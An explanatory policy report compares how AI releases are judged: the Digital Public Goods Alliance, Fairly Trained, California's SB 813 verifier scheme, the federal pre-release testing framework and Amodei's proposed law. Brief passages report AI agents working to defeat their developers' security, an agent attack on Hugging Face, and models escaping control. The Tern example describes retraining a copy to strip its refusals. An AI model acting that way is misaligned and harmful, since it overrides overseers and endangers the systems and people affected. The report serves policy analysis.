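The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a week before that date. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the wording of Article 53(2).

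The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary and had not joined informal talks with the Office. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was reviewing the replies in October, some from Chinese companies, and had not named the recipients.

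The AI Office therefore started with the duty to publish a summary of training data, which an open licence does not remove. Small open developers had shown that they could meet it. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five published summaries and passed four, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, but failed the one for Microsoft's Phi. At that time OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

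No decision on whether a particular licence qualifies was known by early December. One may take a long time, because the Office has more urgent work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Chloé Touzet of the safety group SaferAI, quoted by Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Those models are the most likely to have systemic risk, in which case their licences don't affect whether they are exempt.

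The delay does not imply approval. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the draft becomes law, a developer that wrongly claims the exemption today could still be in a dispute over its licence in the 2030s.

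## Two working certifiers: the Digital Public Goods Alliance and Fairly Trained

Developers who want an outside decision on a model can already apply to two bodies without waiting for the European Commission. Both look beyond the licence. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a partnership backed by the United Nations, keeps a register of open technology that serves development goals and meets its rules on preventing harm. Fairly Trained checks whether developers of generative AI had the rights to their training data.

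### The Alliance's nine indicators

The governments of Norway and Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT started the Digital Public Goods Alliance in late 2019 (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, 2026). A UN panel had called for shared digital tools to help countries reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets for areas such as poverty and health. The Alliance had grown to 60 members by November 2026.

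Applicants can submit software, data, AI systems or collections of content. To become a "digital public good", a product must meet nine indicators in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard*:

1. Relevance: the applicant links the product to specific targets under the development goals.
2. Open licence: the product carries a licence the Alliance accepts.
3. Ownership: a public document shows who owns the product.
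4. Platform independence: if the product needs a closed component, users can replace it with an open one without major changes.
5. Documentation: a technical person new to the project could launch and run it.
6. Data extraction: users can move non-personal data in and out in open formats.
7. Privacy and law: the developer designed the product to comply with applicable laws.
8. Standards: the applicant lists the open standards and good practices it follows.
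9. Do no harm: the applicant describes how it protects personal data, removes illegal content and shields users from harassment, where these apply.

The Alliance relies on the OSI's list of approved licences for software, but only for its second indicator. It deals with harm mainly through the seventh and ninth indicators, which apply to the developer's own design. The first draft of the ModelGo licence required every user to obey the law, and OSI reviewers objected. The Alliance instead asks the developer to comply with the law, so users keep all the freedom the licence gives them. A certifying body can therefore combine freedom criteria with safety criteria, as long as it applies the first to the licence and the second to the developer's design.

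### Review and renewal

Applicants can check their readiness with an online tool before they submit a nomination, which the Alliance's secretariat then assesses. The secretariat also maintains the standard, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, though a separate council considers changes to its text.

The Alliance's approval lasts one year, and then the product has to pass again. This suits products that change, but it creates a lot of work. The registry has held as many as 259 listings in 2026, which means about five reassessments a week in addition to reviewing new applications. In one month in the first half of 2025, the Alliance added nine listings and renewed eight, according to its *2025 DPG Ecosystem Report*.

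The secretariat can work at this pace because the Alliance asks mostly for descriptions and links, which a reviewer can check at a desk. The Alliance judges the design of the core product, not how anyone has set it up locally. If a hospital installed an approved records system badly and exposed its patients' data, the system would keep its listing.

The Alliance would struggle to monitor local use because governments can adopt these products without telling anyone. In November 2026 it published research that traced 18 software products to 244 deployments in 103 countries. Locating them took desk research, consultation with the products' owners and independent verification. The secretariat warned that the counts do not measure what the software achieves.

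### Licences for an AI system

The Digital Public Goods Alliance used to accept AI models only if all the data and software were openly licensed and any personal data raised no difficult privacy questions, as its *Open AI Guide* explains. It replaced this interim rule in May 2025. *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025) sets out the new requirements for each part of an AI system. The table adds the rules for other products.

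| Material | Terms the Alliance accepts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software | OSI-approved licences |
| Collections of content | Creative Commons licences, including some that bar commercial use |
| Datasets submitted on their own | Licences approved by Open Data Commons |
| An AI system's training, validation and test data | Licences that conform to the Open Definition, a test for data and content similar to the OSD |
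| An AI system's code and model architecture | OSI-approved licences |
| An AI system's weights and other parameters | Terms that conform to the OSD |

For weights, the terms must conform to the OSD but do not need OSI approval, so the Alliance's reviewers may have to judge conformity themselves. A developer could argue that OpenMDW meets this requirement for weights, but code in the same release under that licence would fail today because the OSI has not approved it.

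The bigger change requires developers to publish all the data. This is stricter than the OSI's definition, which accepts a detailed description of the data instead. It is also stricter about data licences than the top class of the Model Openness Framework, which accepts datasets under any licence or none. A diagnostic model trained on confidential patient records could meet the OSI's definition but could not become a digital public good.

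### Why the Alliance refuses use restrictions

The secretariat and UNICEF had convened an advisory group in 2023 with more than 50 members, including Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's director, and the lawyer Luis Villa. Gimpel reports in *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that the group considered accepting Responsible AI Licences because preventing harm is one of the Alliance's core requirements.

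Some members replied that use restrictions contradict the freedom to use open-source material for any purpose. Others worried that developers would rely on such a licence instead of testing the model properly. The group decided that licences are the wrong tool for preventing harm because they are hard to enforce, and it did not recommend use restrictions. BLOOM therefore cannot qualify under its current licence.

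The enforcement argument is fairly strong, since nobody has reported a court case over these licences. The worry that the licences create a false sense of security is more speculative, and Gimpel gives no example of a developer who neglected testing because of a licence. Stinckwich and colleagues think use restrictions can express a developer's commitments and should accompany other safeguards. Several groups they consulted, including some in developing countries, supported the licences for that reason.

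### What an AI developer must show about harm

The advisory group wanted to replace licence restrictions with evidence. It proposed that developers show they had tested a model for bias, security and resilience, among other things. It also wanted a compulsory risk assessment, a guide to responsible use, a plan for designing the system safely and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training.

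The Alliance adopted only part of this. According to Mirón Torres, developers must supply information under five headings: effects on people and vulnerable groups, bias and fairness, risks and harms, mitigations, and transparency. They must also document the model's intended uses, its known weaknesses, and where the data came from. The Alliance encourages a fuller risk assessment but does not require one.

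The group had asked developers to publish as much data as they could, but the Alliance required them to publish all of it. The Alliance also relaxed the group's proposed rules on harm, possibly because the group itself worried about burdening small teams. But publishing every training example can be a heavy burden too, and for some developers it is illegal.

Suppose a university submits a model that identifies crop diseases from photographs. It links the model to the goal of ending hunger, publishes the code and weights under Apache 2.0, and releases the photographs under an open licence. It also documents that the model performs poorly on cassava and that the team tested it on farms in two countries. A reviewer can confirm that all this information is there and ask about gaps, but the requirements set no minimum score and the reviewer does not have to run the model.

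If a farmers' cooperative had supplied a tenth of the training photographs but refused to let anyone publish them, the application would fail, even though using them would make the model no more dangerous and might make it more accurate.

### Three AI systems in the registry

In 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three AI systems among its 243 entries. The foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues says the Alliance had not formally recognised any, but it was probably out of date, because the study relies on the Alliance's 2025 figures for this point. Either count is tiny compared with the number of open-weight models.

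Datasets have an easier route than AI models. An organisation that publishes data has already done what the Alliance asks, whereas an AI developer has to publish both the model and everything that went into it. The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), for example, applied with its data on aid spending, and the Alliance confirmed that it met every requirement, including the open licence and the safeguards for privacy and safety.

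### The 2026 assessment

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026) examines why so few AI systems qualify. Researchers at the United Nations University carried out the study with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which released the report on 25 June. The Asian Development Bank funded the study.

Stinckwich and colleagues began with a workshop in New York in June 2025, where 25 experts warned that one-off approvals could become a "rubber stamp" and create false trust. The researchers then reviewed the literature and interviewed 21 people from government, industry, universities and civil society for 30 to 60 minutes each. In early 2026 they surveyed 37 experts, who rated possible features of an AI public good from 1 to 5.

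Of the 20 interviewees whose answers the researchers counted, nine wanted a separate definition for AI, four opposed one and seven preferred to adapt the existing definition. Most interviewees described openness as a matter of degree, which can vary between the parts of a system and change over time.

The ratings suggest that respondents disagreed about priorities. Those from developed countries gave "open-source" an average of 4.67 and "do no harm" 4.47, while those from developing countries gave them 4.18 and 4.73. Respondents in countries less prepared for AI also cared more that a system should be free of charge. In the researchers' network diagrams, ratings for open source and for public benefit tended to move in opposite directions. With 37 respondents, all of these results could easily change in a larger survey.

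Their main conclusion, which does not depend on the ratings, is that neither an open licence nor a stated link to the development goals shows that a system benefits anyone, and that many harms arise only after release. They made ten recommendations in four groups. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) replied for the secretariat in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*.

| Group | Recommendations | Secretariat's reply |
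|---|---|---|
| Standard | Describe openness using the Model Openness Framework; allow controlled access to sensitive data; require evidence that a system is ready for public services; add a short set of indicators for public value and risk | Keeps full openness as the pass mark and regards the evidence as already required |
| Accountability | Build support for governance around the Alliance; publish who is responsible for faults, complaints and remedies | Supports the first, and sees the second as a task for the wider community |
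| Finance | Give public-interest developers access to computing; tie funding and renewal to reported results | Leaves the funding to development banks, donors and governments, and favours smaller local models |
| Equity | Pay for training data in local languages; build local capacity to test and audit AI | Does not require adaptation to local needs, but plans to consider it in a separate collection of AI tools |

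The sharpest disagreement is over sensitive data. Stinckwich and colleagues would let a trusted institution hold the data and control who sees it, under published rules on access and on responsibility for misuse. Gimpel and Mirón Torres admit that the present open-data rule excludes some useful systems, but they do not want to relax it before such institutions exist. They are reviewing the rule this year.

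The secretariat has a point, because "controlled access" could mean that a developer turns down every request. But an outside assessor with access to private patient records could learn more about a medical model than the public can from an incomplete open dataset. The Alliance could test the idea with a few cases and list them separately. Kazakhstan, which joined in November, plans to test frameworks for AI public goods with the bank and the university.

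The secretariat's reply on evidence is less convincing. The researchers wanted tests in local languages and in the setting where a public body would use the system, but the model cards and datasheets the secretariat offers in response describe what the developer did before release. The researchers also note that the advisory group left the "credibility problem of self-reporting" unresolved, since its proposals included no independent check on what applicants submit.

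### How independent the Alliance is

The Alliance accepts products from its own members. Kenya's government plans to nominate at least two tools, and the Inria Foundation in France plans to nominate Pl@ntNet, a biodiversity platform. The Open Data Institute (ODI) is looking through its own tools for candidates and helping to develop criteria for the separate collection of AI tools, which the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGs for AI Collection* describes as building on the standard.

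Membership does not guarantee approval, and the criteria are public. But a strict reader would not call this third-party certification, because some of the organisations that help shape the rules also apply under them, and governments both partner with the judges and use the products. The 2026 study was not fully independent either. The Asian Development Bank belongs to the Alliance, has promised to submit its own products, and employed two of the interviewees. Mirón Torres, the secretariat's chief technology officer, also took part in the consultations.

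### What Fairly Trained certifies

Fairly Trained asks a narrower question and does not care whether a model is open. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, any organisation that makes a generative model or service available can apply. All the training data must fall into one of four categories:

- material that a rights holder supplied for training under a contract
- material under an open licence suited to the use
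- material in the public domain everywhere in the world
- material the developer fully owns

The third category is strict because copyright terms differ between countries. The second needs some judgement. For instance, the Alliance recognises Wikipedia as a digital public good, but Wikipedia's licence has share-alike conditions, and lawyers could disagree about whether the licence suits a closed commercial model.

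The same rules apply to any outside model the developer builds on, and to any model that generated synthetic training data. A start-up that adapts Llama with its own documents would also need Llama's training data to pass. Without this rule, a developer could train one model on copied books, use it to generate a million pages, and present those pages as its own material.

Developers must also have a robust process for checking their data suppliers' rights, and must record which data they use each time they train a model. The check is useful because a dataset's licence can be wrong. Stinckwich and colleagues cite audits that found unclear licences and missing attributions across many training datasets. Without the records, a developer could not show later what data it had used.

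Nobody could do this test by reading a licence, because a licence covers what recipients may do with the model, not where the developer got the data. A company could pass with a closed music generator trained on recordings that a label had licensed for the purpose, even though it offers no public licence. A model under Apache 2.0 would fail if its developer had trained it on articles copied from news sites without permission. A model that generates pictures of crops could pass if the farmers' cooperative had supplied its photographs for training under a contract, but the Alliance would reject it because the photographs are not public.

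### Fees and the evidence behind a certificate

Applicants fill in a short form and then make a full written submission. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. Its fees depend on the applicant's annual revenue.

| Annual revenue | Submission fee | Annual certification fee | Total for the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $150 | $500 | $650 |
| Under $500,000 | $150 | $1,000 | $1,150 |
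| Under $5 million | $250 | $2,000 | $2,250 |
| Under $10 million | $350 | $4,000 | $4,350 |
| Over $10 million | $500 | $6,000 | $6,500 |

These prices are low enough for a small studio, but they limit how much Fairly Trained can check. At $100 an hour, the lowest total, $650, would pay for six and a half hours of work, and the highest, $6,500, would pay for 65. Josh Berkus estimated that checking a large AI system against the OSI's definition would take weeks. Nobody could trace the rights in millions of images for $6,500, so the certifier has to rely largely on the developer's account of its contracts and records.

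A dishonest developer could leave a dataset out of its submission. Fairly Trained's published process does not include inspecting the training files, and as a private body it lacks the legal backing that some proposals would give to state-recognised verifiers. The certificate is still more credible than an unsupported claim, because the developer has had to answer questions and a former employee or a lawsuit could expose any dishonesty.

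The fee structure also gives Fairly Trained a financial reason to approve applicants. Applicants pay the annual fee only if they pass, so Fairly Trained earns $500 from rejecting a large company and $6,500 from approving one. It could remove most of that incentive by charging the same amount for either decision. The OSI charges nothing for reviews, so it does not have this incentive.

Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate every year. Its requirements do not explain how it would withdraw a certificate between evaluations, and they do not oblige developers to report changes to their data. A company that retrained its model on unlicensed material a month after passing might therefore keep its certificate for another eleven months.

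### Harm, uptake and the dispute over permission

Fairly Trained's certificate does not cover what a model can do. A model trained entirely on licensed chemistry textbooks could help people make poisons, and a face generator trained on portraits whose subjects all agreed could still make fake images of other people. Fairly Trained does not require safety tests or review the developer's terms of use or what customers do with the model.

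Fairly Trained's rules exclude many of the models people use most. Developers often train language models on text collected from the web without asking the authors, and would have to retrain them from scratch to qualify. The certificate therefore suits companies that already buy their data, such as makers of music or stock images, better than it suits the developers whose practices artists and writers complain about.

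Some of those developers argue that they need no permission. EU law allows training on some protected works without a licence, so a model can be lawful in Europe and still fail Fairly Trained's test. Fairly Trained applies an ethical rule, so its refusal to certify a model is not a finding that the developer broke the law.

Creators, on the other hand, could object that Fairly Trained counts a licence from a record label or stock image library as consent, even though the label or library itself licenses the work from its creators. A musician who signed a contract twenty years ago might learn only after the model came out that the label had licensed the recordings for AI training. The certificate would be correct, since the label had the necessary rights, but the musician might not call the training fair. The certificate's formal name, "Licensed Model", describes what the organisation checks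 more accurately than "Fairly Trained" does.

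## State-recognised verifiers of AI safety

Fairly Trained has no government backing, and its certificate gives a developer no advantage in court. Several US states have considered schemes that would provide both. The state would license private certifiers, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and might reward developers that pass their tests. These proposals come closest to an independent body that approves AI releases on safety criteria.

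### Licensing the certifiers

The simplest version of the idea is a proposal put to Minnesota legislators. After hearing from the public, the state decides what outcomes it wants, such as a tolerable level of some risk. It then licenses groups of experts who are independent of the AI industry to act as verifiers. Each verifier writes technical criteria for judging whether a company has done enough to reach those outcomes, and checks the models of companies that volunteer. A company that passes gets a seal of approval, and the state can add protection against lawsuits to encourage companies to seek it. The verifier withdraws the seal if a model no longer meets the standard, and the state revokes the licence of a verifier that loses its independence.

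Suppose the state wants to prevent chatbots from giving beginners meaningful help in making a pathogen. One verifier might have biologists question the model for a week. Another might give beginners a laboratory planning task, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. Legislators would decide how much risk to accept, but they would not have to choose between these methods or amend a statute when a better one appeared. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group wanted to divide the work this way.

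States would recognise each other's outcomes and standards, much as they recognise each other's driving licences. That suits developers, who release a model everywhere at once, but the most lenient state could end up setting the standard for the others.

### SB 813 before and after amendment

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, had nearly all of these parts when it was introduced in 2025. The attorney general would have designated verifiers for renewable three-year terms, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Each applicant had to submit a plan for controlling named dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. McNerney's office described the standards as public and voluntary, and said companies that met them would have legal protection.

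The first version of SB 813 offered developers legal immunity (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill offered only a presumption in the developer's favour (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more limited law on 9 September 2026.

| Version | Who recognises verifiers | What verifiers do | Effect on a lawsuit over harm |
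|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certify models and applications | Immunity for certified AI |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Certify models and applications | The court presumes reasonable care unless the claimant disproves it |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, with no official certificate to award | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

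The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), deals almost entirely with how California will recognise verifiers, and does not give them anything to certify. The agency must publish application requirements, criteria for designating an IVO, and procedures for suspending one. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria do not endorse any model.

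An earlier, more ambitious 2026 draft would have had a state commission write minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond its requirements. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the IVOs in that draft "effectively super-auditors".

A companion law, AB 1405, requires all auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the same agency. From January 2029, unregistered auditors may not do this work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Newsom ordered the agency to finish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months ahead of the statute's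 deadline. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites as background apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat their developers' security.

### Other states

Illinois is the only state to have made outside audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year, and auditors must be experienced and have access to all the materials they need (DLA Piper, 2026). The audits cover developers' compliance programmes, and neither California's earlier frontier AI law nor New York's requires them (Cooley, 2026). An Illinois auditor therefore checks whether a company runs its safety programme properly, but does not approve individual models.

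Virginia's General Assembly ordered a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether the state should have independent verification organisations (IVOs) and, if so, whether it could license them. Steptoe (2026) lists the state AI laws enacted up to 3 August, and none of the listed laws that regulate developers is from Minnesota. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the verifiers and large developers would hire them. As of early December 2026, no state is known to have enacted the whole arrangement of licensed verifiers, certified models and a legal reward.

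### Who pays the verifier

Expertise is a good reason to use private verifiers, because testing advanced models takes skills and computing that few state agencies have. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supported the 2025 bill from a free-market position, on the grounds that it managed risk without heavy-handed regulation. But private verifiers are short of resources too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the credits free, and that the investigators ran a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

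Developers also choose their verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. A strict verifier might lose customers to a rival with easier criteria, and the public might not notice the difference because both would hold a state licence. There are also very few customers. Six companies sent representatives to the White House in December to discuss its voluntary AI accord, and a verifier that depended on firms like these could hardly risk offending one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

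Under SB 813, an IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but no payment may depend on the result. Fairly Trained's annual fee, which companies pay only if they pass, would break that rule. Verifiers would still have an incentive to win repeat business, because one that failed a large laboratory would be paid for that assessment but might never get another from that laboratory.

In November a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended that California consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. This seems to be the best remedy proposed so far, because verifiers would gain nothing by being lenient. Developers could no longer pick a team they trusted with unreleased models, but the state could let them object to a team on security grounds without letting them choose its replacement.

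The panel also wanted the state to license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. SB 813 already directs the agency to plan for suspending IVOs over conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. IVOs must report each year on their methods and funding, but may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

These checks would catch a dishonest verifier more easily than a lenient one. A verifier could follow its published method, keep excellent records and still use a test that nearly every model passes. The agency could detect this only by repeating some of the tests or comparing verdicts with later accidents, and the law requires neither. Serious accidents are also too rare to give the agency a useful record quickly.

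*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, made a similar complaint about a proposal from OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had explained how state laws would be overridden in much more detail than the measurement methods and assessor institutions that the rest of the proposal depended on. A licensing law creates demand for competent verifiers but cannot supply them by its deadline.

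### Liability for certified harm

Legal protection was the main attraction of the 2025 bill and its most objectionable part. If a certified model gave a patient dangerous advice, the March version would have made the developer immune from the patient's claim, even if the verifier had missed an obvious fault. The May version would have let the patient sue but required them to prove that the developer had been careless, even though the developer and the verifier would have held most of the evidence.

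The presumption applied only if the model held its certificate when the injury happened, so a developer that lost the certificate lost the protection too. Supporters could also argue that a developer deserves some credit for submitting to tests that its competitors avoided. That argument is reasonable if the tests are demanding, but if verifiers compete to be lenient, the patient bears the harm.

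Under the enacted law, a court may weigh the audit like other evidence. Mondaq suggests that this could help a company defend itself, though the meaning is unclear. The audit could also hurt the company, because AB 1405 requires audit reports to list the deficiencies found and the measures to fix them. If the developer had ignored that list, the patient could use it as good evidence against the developer.

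The weaker reward is fairer to victims, but it leaves developers with less reason to volunteer. California's panel responded by recommending compulsory verification. Under its report, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Legislators return on 7 December. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* notes that none of the recommendations is law yet, though the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

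### Management-system certificates

Companies can already get an accredited certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An auditor checks whether the organisation has such a system and follows it.

The certificate applies to an organisation, not to a particular release. A company could hold one and still publish a dangerous model if it had assessed the risk, recorded its decision and followed its own procedure. An auditor might check that someone was responsible for approving the licence or usage policy, but would not judge whether its terms were good.

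SB 813 requires the agency, where practicable, to let companies reuse audits that satisfy substantially similar requirements. Mondaq gives ISO 42001 as one framework whose audits might count after a gap analysis. Reuse would save money on questions about staffing and record-keeping, but it would be a mistake for questions about what a particular model can do, because an ISO 42001 auditor need not have tested the model.

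### The federal testing framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework under which the government would test advanced models before release. Officials showed companies the framework on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the government gets 30 days to review a model. During that time the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Various officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

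The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House still hadn't published the text, and the order makes the tests of cyber capabilities classified. A private review can be useful to the government, but it doesn't work as certification for anyone else, because outsiders can see neither the criteria nor the result.

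The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once released. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported for the Daily Signal that officials were considering whether to add open-weight models. The exclusion is backwards for safety, because a developer can correct a closed model if a problem is found after release, whereas a review before release is the last chance to stop an open one.

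Chinese open-weight models already lead the market, and delaying American ones could help them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise in which laboratories that wanted antitrust protection to cooperate on security would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. This would make the evaluators' job harder, because failing a model would also disrupt a release schedule that the government wanted.

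The White House has since added a voluntary accord with the companies. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as relying largely on measures such as internal and external auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at the December meeting the companies agreed to hire, by 31 December, an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies choose the auditor themselves, so the problem of leniency arises here too, and the auditor has no state licence to lose.

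### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei argued on 30 November that voluntary measures are not enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from the premise that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles that he wants in a law for the most advanced developers:

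- Developers assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
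- A much more capable model may not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- A qualified agency sets capability thresholds that developers may not cross without matching improvements in safety.

The second principle is closest to an IVO scheme, but testing would be compulsory and passing would not exempt a company from liability. Amodei also wants the federal law to leave states free to demand more. He gives no values for the thresholds, so the agency would have to set them, which is the hardest part.

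Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they regulate. He had explained the charge in August, when he attacked a proposal for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for tests and China would win.

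In October Sacks objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier, the same threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that the bill would eventually cover start-ups. He has a point about a fixed threshold, because computing gets cheaper and more companies exceed it each year. His objection is weaker against the November plan, which would apply only to frontier companies and relies on capability thresholds.

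The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic, whatever its motives, can afford evaluators and delays that a smaller rival could not. But the plan would also bind Anthropic, and the company has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The risk of capture would be greatest if the established companies also chose the testers or wrote the tests.

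Sacks also fears censorship. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicts that a federal department would hold back models until developers met its concerns about "disinformation and misinformation". Tests of whether a model helps with pathogens or cyberattacks leave little room for such censorship, but a verifier asked to approve models as "responsible" in general would have much more, so it would need narrower criteria.

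### Release terms and weights that nobody can recall

None of these schemes has criteria for release terms. SB 813 does not mention licences or usage policies, the federal framework tests capabilities, and none of Amodei's five principles, as Diario TI summarises them, concerns what a developer's terms allow. A verifier could still consider release terms as one safeguard among several. For a closed model, it could ask whether the usage policy forbids the dangerous use, whether the developer detects breaches and how quickly it closes accounts. It would have to give the same policy much less credit for open weights, where it is very hard to enforce.

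The schemes also rely on being able to correct a mistake. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic, which says it had about 90 minutes' notice, could not check its users' citizenship, so it shut everyone out. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, count this among restrictions that the government lifted within weeks. Nobody could have withdrawn published weights in this way. California's panel wants large developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. No open-weight release could pass that test if it covered copies on other people's computers.

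Under the May 2025 version of SB 813, the developer of an open-weight model would have lost its legal protection on the day the verifier decertified the model, while thousands of copies that it could neither fix nor stop people using went on running. That would have been a strong incentive to test thoroughly before publishing, but it might also have persuaded a cautious developer never to publish. If instead the certificate stayed in force and someone retrained a copy to remove its safeguards, a court would have had to decide whether the altered copy was still the certified model.

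A verifier of open weights would need to do most of its work before release and test more than the version the developer submits. For example, it could retrain a copy to remove the refusals and then measure what the model can do. SB 813 as enacted is poorly suited to this, since its criteria for independent verification organisations refer to a system or model "in operation". Anthropic wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It sells access to closed models, so the rule would burden some of its competitors, but this does not invalidate the argument for including open weights.

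Such a verifier could reach different verdicts on the same model for different forms of release. It might approve release through the developer's own service, with monitoring and accounts the developer can close, but refuse to approve publication of the weights. It would judge on safety criteria, and the wording of the licence would hardly affect the verdict.

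## One release put to every test: safety criteria and freedom criteria compared

The bodies and tests that judge AI releases would often give different results for the same model. Suppose a company has trained a language model called Tern but has not decided how to release it.

Tern writes good code. The company trained it mostly on web text, without asking the authors. The training took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Tern refuses to help anyone break into a computer network, but an engineer can retrain a copy in a day so that it stops refusing. That copy can take over a small, poorly defended network on its own.

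The company is considering four plans:

- (a) publish the weights under Apache 2.0
- (b) publish the weights under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M
- (c) publish the weights under a licence modelled on Llama 4's, with a list of banned uses and a limit on companies with more than 700 million users
- (d) keep the weights private and offer access through an interface, under a usage policy

Under the first three plans, the company would also publish its training code under Apache 2.0 and a detailed description of the training data, but not the data itself. The table gives the likely results. The last row is hypothetical, because California has not yet written its criteria for recognising verifiers. It assumes a verifier that refuses any release that would let a beginner break into a network.

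| Test | (a) Apache 2.0 | (b) OpenRAIL | (c) Llama-style licence | (d) Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSI review | Passes: already approved | Fails: bans some uses | Fails: bans some uses and singles out large companies | No licence to review |
| OSAID | Probably passes, if the data description is detailed enough | Fails: bans some uses | Fails: bans some uses | Fails: weights private |
| RAIL naming rule | Not a RAIL: no use restrictions | OpenRAIL-M | A RAIL, but not an "Open" one | Probably not a RAIL: no copy to pass on |
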